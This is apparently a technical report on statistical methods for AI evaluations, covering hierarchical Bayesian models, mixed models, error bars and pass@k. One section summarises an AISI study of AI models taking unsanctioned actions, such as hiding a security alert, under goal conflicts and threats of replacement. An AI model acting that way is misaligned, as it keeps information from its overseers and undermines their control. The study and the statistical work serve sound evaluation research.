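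GPT-4o outperformed Claude under both conventional t-tests and HiBayES on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, and on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions. The HiBayES 95% intervals on DS-1000 were .34 to .40 for Claude and .47 to .53 for GPT-4o. On BoolQ they were .75 to .78 for Claude and .80 to .83 for GPT-4o.

These intervals too are almost identical to conventional 95% intervals. Luettgau and colleagues attribute the greater width of their intervals to partial pooling, but most of the difference again comes from comparing 95% intervals with single standard errors. Partial pooling made little difference with this many questions.

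The same priors could matter a great deal in a small test. Suppose the spread between benchmarks is 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which is at the high end of what the prior allows. For a benchmark with 20 trials and a success rate near 50%, only about a sixth of the estimate would come from its own data. An evaluator who copied the paper's priors could almost erase real differences between small benchmarks from the estimated results.

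The same statistical model can include a third AI model or a fifth benchmark, which is one practical advantage over t-tests. Each extra t-test adds another chance of a false alarm, so analysts have to correct for the number of tests. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no such correction. Partial pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but how well this works depends on the priors and on whether the groups are similar.

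The analysis also doesn't use the fact that both AI models answered the same questions, because the statistical model includes only their total numbers of correct answers on each benchmark. Comparing the answers question by question would remove some of the variation caused by easy and hard questions, and usually give a more precise estimate of the difference between the AI models.

### Example 3: tasks that agents always or never solve

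The third example is closest to the agent tests that governments run. AISI tested four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools, to find out whether more reasoning effort improved their results. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini ran at several effort settings, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without reasoning. AISI planned ten trials per task and collected 11,650 observations, but the number varied widely by model, from 4,664 for o3-mini to 789 for GPT-4.5-preview, which is fewer than five per task.

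On most tasks, an AI model succeeded in every trial or in none. A binomial distribution fits such data badly. If ten trials each have a 50% chance of success, all ten will have the same result only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

A beta-binomial model allows the success rate itself to vary around its predicted value p:

Y ~ Binomial(n, θ),

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ).

The parameter φ controls how much the actual rate θ varies. When φ is large, θ stays close to p and the model behaves like an ordinary binomial, but when φ is small, θ is often close to 0 or 1. With p = 0.5 and φ = 1, the probability of ten identical results rises to about 35%.

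This also changes the uncertainty. The variance of the number of successes is

n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(φ + 1)].

For ten trials and φ = 1, the term in square brackets is 5.5, so the standard error is about 2.3 times what the binomial formula gives.

In AISI's version, the predicted rate p depends on the AI model, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort:

logit(p) = AI model + difficulty + γ × effort + task.

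The ordinary binomial model that AISI used for comparison had the same terms. It could represent a task that is hard for every agent, but it was poorly suited to representing one that o1 always solves and o3-mini never does. The beta-binomial model can represent such a task because it gives every combination of AI model, task and effort its own θ.

Luettgau and colleagues compared three statistical models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each would predict new data. Adding parameters nearly always improves the fit to existing data, so WAIC includes a penalty:

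WAIC = fit to the observed results − effective number of parameters.

Fit here is the sum of the log probabilities that the statistical model gives to the results. The values are negative, and those closer to zero mean a better fit. The beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort fit better than both the binomial model that included it and a "null" binomial model that did not.

The first comparison supports using a beta-binomial model, because only the distribution changed. Luettgau and colleagues also take the result as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the winning model differs from the null model both in including reasoning effort and in using a better distribution, so either could explain its lead. A beta-binomial model without reasoning effort would have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

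The estimates of γ, the effect of effort, provide better evidence. For o3-mini, the 95% interval was above zero at all three difficulty levels. For o1, it was above zero on easy and medium tasks but included zero on hard ones. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that more effort did not help o1 on hard tasks, but an interval that includes zero can also include a useful gain.

The intervals for the other two AI models also included zero, but they don't show how those models respond to more reasoning. AISI tested each model at only one setting, so these estimates come almost entirely from the prior.

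Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for tests with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. Their three examples each contained thousands of observations in total, although one of them, GAIA, had few trials per task. The examples show how to use the method but not how accurate its intervals are when data are scarce. Measuring that accuracy would require simulated tests with known success rates, which other researchers have since run on simpler Bayesian models.

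### What overlapping intervals show

Luettgau and colleagues compare two AI models by checking whether the models' 95% credible intervals overlap. They conclude that performance differs if the intervals are separate, and that it is equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive.

The rule for differences is safe but misses many real ones. Suppose two AI models have success rates of .50 and .60, each with a standard error of .03. Their 95% intervals are about .44 to .56 and .54 to .66, so they overlap and the result counts as inconclusive. But if the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

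√(.03² + .03²) ≈ .042.

The difference of .10 is about 2.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about .02 to .18. With little prior information, the probability that the second AI model is better is about 99%.

Confidence intervals that do not overlap establish a difference, but overlapping ones do not rule it out. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gives the reason as an inequality: √(s₁² + s₂²) is never larger than s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors. When the standard errors are equal, requiring that 95% intervals not overlap is like using a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a simpler Bayesian method for evaluations, uses the same cautious rule.

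The rule for equivalence is more dangerous, because two models can count as equivalent simply because one has too little data. Suppose a new AI model succeeds in 5 of 10 trials and an older one in 700 of 1,000. With uniform priors, the new model's interval runs from about 23% to 77% and the older model's from about 67% to 73%. Because the first interval contains the second, the models perform equally well under the paper's rule. Yet the older model could be 47 percentage points better, or the new one 7 points better. Running more trials of the new model would narrow its interval and could remove the apparent equivalence.

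To show equivalence, evaluators need to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as anything under five percentage points. They can then estimate the probability that the true difference is that small, using the posterior samples HiBayES already produces. In each sample, they subtract one AI model's success rate from the other's, and the share of differences between −5 and +5 points is the estimate. The weakness is therefore in the recommended rule, and evaluators can use the statistical models without that rule.

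### The case for simpler error bars

Many evaluators may not need a hierarchical model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows researchers with some training in statistics how to calculate standard errors for test scores using a few general assumptions. The method requires no prior or sampling, and anyone who applies the same formula to the same data gets the same answer.

It can also deal with some nested data. For related questions, such as several about one passage of text, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the similarity of results in the same group:

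SE² (clustered) = SE² (simple) + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ).

The sum covers every ordered pair of different results i and j from the same group, N is the total number of results, and ȳ is their average. If results in a group tend to be similar, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the earlier example of ten tasks with 20 trials each, the clustered formula corrects the main mistake without a Bayesian model, raising the standard error from 3.5 to 15.5 percentage points, the same as treating each task as a single observation.

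Luettgau and colleagues reply that these methods rest on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. They put the minimum at about 20 to 30 observations per group, more than some agent tests produce. They also overstate the methods' requirements, saying that the data must be normally distributed and, for t-tests, that groups must have equal variance. The theorem describes the distribution of the average, so individual results can be simple successes and failures, and a common version of the t-test allows unequal variances.

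Their concern about small samples has better support. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Because they knew the true success rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, conventional 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, built by repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow.

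For independent questions, however, Bowyer and colleagues found that a better conventional formula, the Wilson interval, worked about as well as a Bayesian one. An agent that succeeds in five of five trials shows the difference:

| Method | 95% interval for 5 successes in 5 trials |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 54% to 99.6% |

The Bayesian method had a clearer advantage when questions came in groups. Bowyer and colleagues used a beta-binomial model in which each group's success rate varies around an overall rate, much like a small version of AISI's GAIA model. It was the only method they compared that gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Clustered standard errors failed in small samples, probably because it is hard to estimate how much groups differ from only a few of them.

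The simulations gave Bayesian methods some advantage, because the analysis used the same priors that had generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tried data from other distributions too, including some in which AI models nearly always succeeded. The Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as accurate as the conventional ones, especially in small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with AISI about which priors to use. They prefer broad, uniform priors for success rates, so that the test results determine the error bars, and warn that stronger priors can introduce bias. Luettgau and colleagues consider it unreasonable to treat every success rate as equally likely when evaluators know that a test is hard or have tested similar AI models before. They recommend mildly informative priors and argue that stating them openly lets other researchers criticise them. For a government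 test, repeating the analysis with several priors would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. This check matters most when there are few groups, as in the example with two domains.

Later work has not settled whether evaluators should use Bayesian or conventional statistics. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray grouped similar prompts automatically and analysed them with a Bayesian hierarchical model. This reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to hostile prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats package, uses conventional methods, although it counts one of its recommendations as evidence for Bayesian ones. It treats this choice as less important than getting evaluators to report any uncertainty. NIST has developed a related approach using mixed-effects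 models, which also separate variation at different levels.

A Wilson interval is enough for a single AI model and independent tasks, and it takes one line of code. A hierarchical model is more useful when there are many small groups and evaluators want an estimate for each. With only two or three groups, evaluators can learn little from either approach about groups outside the test.

### The software

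AISI released HiBayES as an open-source Python package that reads the logs produced by Inspect. According to the package's website, *HiBayES*, it includes ready-made statistical models, convergence checks and plots, and users can add their own. It also tracks versions of the data, code and results so that others can repeat an analysis. AISI intends it for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models, mainly to make repeated evaluations easier to run and audit.

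The package is still in development, and UK AISI's *Getting Started* warns users to expect bugs and changes. UK AISI has used hierarchical Bayesian analysis to check optstop, its tool for deciding when to stop running trials, and has applied generalised linear models to errors by AI graders.

### A study that used the package without partial pooling

*Propensity Inference*, an April 2026 AISI study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, shows how the package works on a large research project. The team investigated why AI models sometimes take actions that violate norms or human intentions, such as hiding a security alert while filtering spam. They built 11 simulated environments and randomly varied 12 factors, including whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the humans. They collected 628,653 trials from 23 models.

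They used HiBayES for the analysis, but their statistical model was a Bayesian logistic regression without partial pooling:

logit(p) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂.

Here p is the probability of an unsanctioned action, and each c is the effect of one factor. Each combination of AI model and environment had its own baseline b. When Järviniemi and colleagues combined several environments or AI models, they assumed each factor had the same effect in all of them. The priors were Normal(−3, 3) for the baselines, centred on a rate of about 5%, and Normal(0, 1) for the effects.

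The number of trials varied greatly between AI models and environments. To stop the largest groups from dominating the results, Järviniemi and colleagues weighted the data so that every AI model counted equally, and gave less weight to environments based on the same scenario. They described this as "somewhat unprincipled". Weighting can also make intervals too narrow, because one trial from a small group may count as several.

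Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that a hierarchical model would be more principled. Each AI model would have an average sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in a particular environment would vary around that average. Thousands of trials in one environment would then be good evidence about that environment but only one observation of the average. The researchers did not use this approach because it would have needed many more environments to give precise estimates, and their 11 environments came from only six basic scenarios. The simpler model's narrower intervals therefore partly reflect its assumption that effects are the same in every environment.

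The study departed from good practice in two other ways. In some analyses the four chains did not converge to the same answer, and the researchers discarded those that fitted the data less well than the best ones. This does not explain why the chains disagreed, and the remaining chains may cover only part of the posterior. The researchers also compared statistical models without penalising those with more parameters. They realised late in the project that WAIC or a similar correction would have been better, but estimated that it would have made little difference.

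That comparison produced one of the main results. It divided the factors into six "strategic" ones, such as threats to replace the AI model, and six others, such as the date. If A, B and C are the improvements in fit from adding the strategic factors, the other factors and all 12, the share due to strategic factors is

(A − B + C) / (2C).

With hypothetical improvements of 60, 50 and 100, the share would be 55%. In the study, it was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues left six of the 23 AI models out of this result because their estimates, based on little evidence, mostly reflected the priors.

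UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving an AI model an explicit goal, or a conflict with human goals, changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. The paper describes this as a change in the rate, but the odds and the rate change by similar factors only when the behaviour is rare. The rate across all trials was 21%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 from there gives a rate of about 29%, which is just under 1.4 times as high.

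## NIST's statistical model of benchmark accuracy

A score of 90% on a science test may describe how well an AI model does on the questions in that test, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". NIST published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. It covers the analysis of results, while CAISI's draft NIST AI 800-2 covers benchmark testing more broadly.

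### Two targets, two standard errors

Suppose an AI model attempts each of N questions R times, and let pᵢ be its probability of success on question i. Benchmark accuracy is the average over those N questions:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

Generalized accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the whole population of questions, which is usually hypothetical. Miller proposed in 2024 that evaluators treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen pool.

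The observed success rate is an estimate of both, but its standard error depends on the target. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give formulas that use two kinds of variance. The within-question variance, w, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is large when the AI model often solves a question on one trial and fails it on the next. The between-question variance, b, is the variance of pᵢ, which is large when the AI model finds some questions easy and others hard. The standard errors are

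benchmark accuracy: √(w / (N × R))

generalized accuracy: √((b + w/R) / N).

More trials per question reduce w/R but leave b unchanged. Only more questions reduce the uncertainty that comes from b.

Suppose an AI model always solves 50 of 100 questions and never solves the other 50. Every pᵢ is either 1 or 0, so w is zero and the benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. But b is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Running each question a thousand times would not reduce this error, because another 100 questions from the same population could easily include 45 or 55 that the model can solve.

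The table compares this AI model with two others that also average 50% on 100 questions.

| Chance of solving each question | Trials per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error, generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
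| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% on every question | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% on every question | 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Miller shows that, in the evenly spread case, even an unlimited number of repeated trials would remove only two-thirds of the variance in the estimate of generalized accuracy.

With one trial per question, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 5 points in all three cases, so an evaluator can report it without knowing which case applies. To calculate the standard error for benchmark accuracy, the evaluator must estimate w, which takes at least two trials per question. To estimate w, the evaluator calculates p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) from the observed success rate p̂ᵢ on each question, averages the results and multiplies by R/(R − 1), because the plain average is too low when R is small.

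Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness. On true-or-false questions, an AI model at temperature 0 always gives its more probable answer. If its chances of being right at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, each one becomes either 0 or 100% at temperature 0. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra trials cannot reduce it.

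### Which target an evaluator needs

Benchmark accuracy is enough when evaluators care about the specific questions in the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving-theory test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems. Benchmark accuracy is also the right measure for checking that a copy of an AI model works properly. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the result with the developer's published score to rule out configuration errors. Both scores came from the same questions, so uncertainty about other questions was irrelevant.

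Most government tests are meant to measure a general ability, so generalized accuracy is the more useful target. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI reported scores of 95.5% ± 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and 91.4% ± 2.0 for GLM-5.2, which correspond to 189 and 181 correct answers out of 198. These error bars match the formula for generalized accuracy with one trial per question. If the two estimates were independent, the 4-point gap would have a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too large to rule out luck in the choice of questions.

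CAISI also reports a score of 100.0% ± 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems. An error of zero may be nearly right for those 30 problems, but it cannot be right for similar problems in general. Even if the AI model always solves all 30, a Wilson interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 89% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of pooling repeated trials as though they were independent. They tested 16 AI models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For a typical AI model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

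Repeating the problems could not have helped much, because AI models either passed all five trials or failed all five on about 80% of them. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited trials would have narrowed the typical AI model's interval by only 14%. That figure applies to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and it would probably be higher at a temperature that made the answers more varied.

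Extra trials are more useful when two AI models are compared question by question, because much of the between-question variance then cancels out. In comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of AI models, Wang found that randomness in the answers typically mattered more than the remaining variation between questions. If two AI models each answer the 164 questions of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, once and score about 50%, the smallest difference that comparing their overall scores can detect is about 11 points. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

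### The mixed model, term by term

The formulas above make no assumption about the shape of the distribution of difficulty. Keller and colleagues compare such methods, which they call regression-free, with a generalized linear mixed model. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, researchers in other fields often use these models but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version for AI model i and question j is

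Yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

logit(pᵢⱼ) = θᵢ − δⱼ

δⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ).

Yᵢⱼ, the result of one trial, is 1 with probability pᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. The link function is the logit, which converts a probability to log-odds, as in HiBayES.

Each AI model's ability, θᵢ, is a fixed effect, so the analyst estimates a separate value for each one and makes no assumption about how abilities vary. Each question's difficulty, δⱼ, is a random effect. The analyst treats the difficulties as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, τ. A new question is another draw from this distribution, so the analysis can cover the wider population of questions. The name "mixed model" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects.

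An AI model with an ability of 1 solves a question of average difficulty (δ = 0) 73% of the time. It solves one with a difficulty of 2 27% of the time, and one with a difficulty of −2 about 95% of the time. Its generalized accuracy is its average success rate over the whole distribution of difficulty, which is about 65% if τ is 2. This is lower than 73% because hard questions reduce the success rate by more than easy ones raise it.

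The mixed model can give narrower intervals because it uses information the simpler methods leave out. Suppose an AI model fails ten of 200 questions. A regression-free method estimates how common such hard questions are from those ten failures. A mixed model uses every AI model's results to estimate how difficulty varies across all 200 questions, then calculates how often very hard ones should occur. But that calculation relies on difficulty following a normal curve, especially among the hardest questions.

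HiBayES uses similar equations but also needs priors, sampling and convergence checks, while analysts can fit a mixed model without priors. Luettgau and colleagues recommend choosing between Bayesian and conventional hierarchical models based on whether the analyst wants to include prior knowledge. The two should agree closely with plenty of data and weak priors. *A closed form solution for Bayesian analysis* (2026) reports similar coverage for both in simulations of a simpler mixed model.

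### Results from 22 AI models

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 AI models to three public benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). BIG-Bench Hard has 23 kinds of task, many of which involve reasoning. Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages, and half of its 400 questions per language require cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, according to *Global MMLU* (2024).

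#### Interval width

On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. The simplest method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than those of a valid regression-free method, because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty even though the set of questions is fixed.

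For generalized accuracy, the simple method was valid but gave the widest intervals. The regression-free method narrowed them by using several trials per question, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST notes that two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Showing that one of them is better at science would then require more questions, even if it was clearly better on GPQA-Diamond.

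According to NIST, the mixed model has an advantage only if it is well specified, meaning that its equations describe the data reasonably well. Otherwise, its narrower intervals may be wrong.

#### Question difficulty and human labels

The mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. Evaluators can use these estimates to find questions worth checking, such as one that strong AI models fail as often as weak ones because the answer key is wrong.

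The question writers had also rated the questions' difficulty, with labels such as "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert". The median estimated difficulty was almost the same for these three groups, though it should have risen from hard undergraduate questions to expert ones if the labels predicted difficulty for AI models. The groups differed more in their spread, which was widest for hard undergraduate questions and narrowest for expert ones.

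NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The benchmark's selection process could also have weakened the relationship. Its creators kept a question in the Diamond set only if both experts who tried it answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. This removed many of the questions that people found easiest or hardest, leaving a narrower range of difficulty. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should not assume that a test becomes harder for AI models as its questions become more advanced for people.

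#### Variance within and between questions

Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how results vary, as two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is valid. A set of the tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on both. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the table task were more consistent on each individual question but varied more from question to question.

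For a single AI model, each of these two differences implies the other. The variance between questions (b) and the variance within questions (w) add up to the total variance of a single trial, which is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. At 83%, the total is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14. If two tasks have the same average, the one with less variance within questions must therefore have more between them.

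The split still affects what an evaluator should do next. At one extreme, an AI model always solves the same 83% of the questions and never solves the rest, so asking again doesn't help. At the other, it has an 83% chance of solving each question, so the most common of five independent answers to a valid-or-invalid question would be right about 96% of the time. Elicitation can bring out more ability in the second model, although both have the same score.

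Guessing may explain some of the inconsistency on the fallacy questions. If an AI model knew the answer to 66% of them and guessed the rest, it would score 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 83%. About 60% of the variance would then be within questions. Eight of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only two possible answers, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025). A plain logit model allows the success rate on a very hard question to fall to zero, but a guesser would be right half the time on these tasks and a quarter of the time on GPQA-Diamond. Analysts can add a guessing rate g:

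pᵢⱼ = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

### When the questions are not a random sample

The standard error for generalized accuracy accounts for the variation that comes from drawing questions at random, but people who build benchmarks rarely draw them that way. The creators of BIG-Bench Hard started with more than 200 tasks and removed any on which the best reported AI model beat the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). They also dropped tasks with too few examples or without a human baseline. The remaining tasks overrepresent the weaknesses of AI models at that time, so a score on them is a poor estimate of general reasoning ability, and its confidence interval does not account for this bias.

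GPQA-Diamond has the same problem. Its creators used the test described above to select 198 of 448 questions, so generalized accuracy can refer only to questions that would pass a similar selection. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which used the newest 100 suitable problems on a programming website, minus one they later dropped. They describe the wider population as an idealisation.

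Evaluators can state the claim more honestly if they define the population before they write or choose the questions. For a hacking test, the population might be all vulnerabilities of a certain type that researchers disclosed in a given year. A random sample from that list would support a narrower but clearer conclusion than a collection of whatever exercises were available.

### Questions that share a topic

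Even a random sample needs clustered standard errors if its questions come in related groups. Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example belong to 20 topics, and the AI model solves either all five questions on a topic or none. The evaluator then has only 20 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points instead of 5.

Miller found effects of this size in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Global-MMLU Lite also contains translated questions, so an analyst who treated every translation as independent could similarly understate the standard error.

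The problem can be severe in benchmarks that generate many questions from a few originals. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the school mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates derived from 100 original questions, with 50 versions of each template. Its 12,500 questions therefore come from at most 100 independent originals from which to generalise.

A mixed model can include the groups if the analyst adds a random effect γ for the topic:

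logit(pᵢⱼ) = θᵢ − γ_topic − δⱼ.

Without that term, the mixed model's interval is too narrow. Which groups to include depends on the claim. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) averages all the questions on each subject before testing for differences, which allows conclusions about new subjects but treats the prompt wording as fixed. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts must also measure how much results vary between prompts.

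### False precision from the wrong model

The simple mixed model assumes that, apart from differences in overall ability, each question is equally hard for every AI model. An AI model that is strong in chemistry but weak in physics violates this assumption. Adding an effect for each combination of AI model and subject would account for such differences, but estimating these effects takes more data.

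In its assessments of Chinese AI models, CAISI uses the same ability-minus-difficulty equation to combine results from many benchmarks. It then converts ability to the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The equation assumes this ratio is the same for every task, so the ratings can hide differences in how the two models compare from task to task.

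Scores on individual benchmarks suggest smaller and less even gaps. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek 46%, an odds ratio of about 4.4. On GPQA-Diamond the ratio was about 2.2, and on one set of mathematics problems both scored 96%. Averaging over easy and hard questions explains part of the discrepancy, since both models get the easiest questions right and the hardest wrong. A few questions that neither can solve could explain more. But DeepSeek may also have been closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics than in other subjects, which a single ability rating cannot show.

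CAISI's separate analysis of hacking supports this concern. In July, the centre found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. An official who judged the risk of cyberattacks by the overall rating would have underestimated it.

The statistical model can also affect individual scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of a set of 285 hacking exercises and used the fitted equation to predict its results on the rest, so its score of 32% was partly a prediction. This saves money, but a prediction is least trustworthy for an AI model with unusual strengths.

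*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that measuring ability is different from measuring accuracy. Some versions of the statistical models used to estimate ability give more weight to questions that separate strong AI models from weak ones more sharply, so two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. The simple version avoids this if both AI models attempted the same questions the same number of times and the analyst weights all questions equally.

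A more complex statistical model does not always give better estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of fitting models of ability and difficulty under 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Both situations are common in AI testing, where evaluators often compare a few dozen AI models that fall into clusters.

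NIST notes some ways to check a mixed model's assumptions. Evaluators can compare the predicted share of questions that an AI model always or never solves with the actual share. They can also fit the mixed model to half the questions and predict the results on the other half. If a mixed model gives a much narrower interval than the regression-free method, it is sensible to report both, so that readers can see how much of the precision depends on the extra assumptions.

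### Extending the model to agents

For tests of agents, analysts can add the scaffold to the mixed model as another source of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used mixed models to analyse 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks, with separate random effects for tasks, AI models, scaffolds and their combinations. It then estimated how well each test would reproduce a ranking under new conditions, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

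The tests ranked fixed combinations of AI model and scaffold well, with values from 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the AI models themselves were much less dependable, with values from 0.15 to 0.84. More tasks could not solve this problem, because most of the benchmarks for which Hardy and colleagues list the scaffolds used only two. With an unlimited number of tasks on one benchmark, the value would approach

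σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n),

where σ²_M is the variance between AI models, σ²_MA is the variance from some AI models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and a test uses two scaffolds, the limit is 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised the value by less than 0.1. An institute that wanted to rank AI models independently of their scaffolds would therefore gain more from a third scaffold than from hundreds of extra tasks.

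## How many trials to run, and how to report reliability

Adding tasks usually improves an estimate of general ability more than adding trials of each task. But evaluators need repeated trials to measure how consistently an agent performs on the same task, and to judge how sure they can be that it cannot do something.

### What repetition can show

Suppose an agent has probability p of solving a task on each independent trial. The chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, sometimes written pass^k, is p^k. With p = 30% and k = 5, pass@k is 83% and pass^k is 0.2%.

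The right figure to report depends on the risk. Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success, such as someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer. The single-trial rate of 30% is better for an attack that offers only one chance. The rate of success in every trial matters when people rely on an agent without checking its work, for instance to issue refunds.

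An average over many tasks is not enough to calculate either figure. The two agents below have the same average success rate.

| Agent | Average success rate | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 30% of tasks, never solves the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Has a 30% chance on every task | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |

Evaluators therefore need to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If a task has c successes in n trials, the usual estimate is

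1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Three successes in ten trials give a pass@5 of 92%. Putting the observed rate of 30% into the simple formula gives 83%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

*Don't Pass@k* recommends replacing pass@k with an estimated success rate and a credible interval. On mathematics competitions, this approach produced stable rankings from fewer trials. The advice is sensible for ranking models, but an official worried about an attacker with many attempts still needs pass@k, which evaluators can calculate from the same estimate.

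When an agent fails every trial, it is useful to report the highest success rate that is still plausible. An agent with success rate p fails n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

| Trials, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
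| 300 | 1% |

Twenty failures can therefore offer little reassurance. If the true rate is 14%, an attacker who tries another 20 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same arithmetic limits claims of reliability, since five successes in five trials rule out only success rates below 55%.

### How optstop decides when to stop

Most evaluators choose a number of trials in advance and run every task that many times. AISI's optstop instead checks the results during the test and stops testing the parts whose results are already precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method and its validation.

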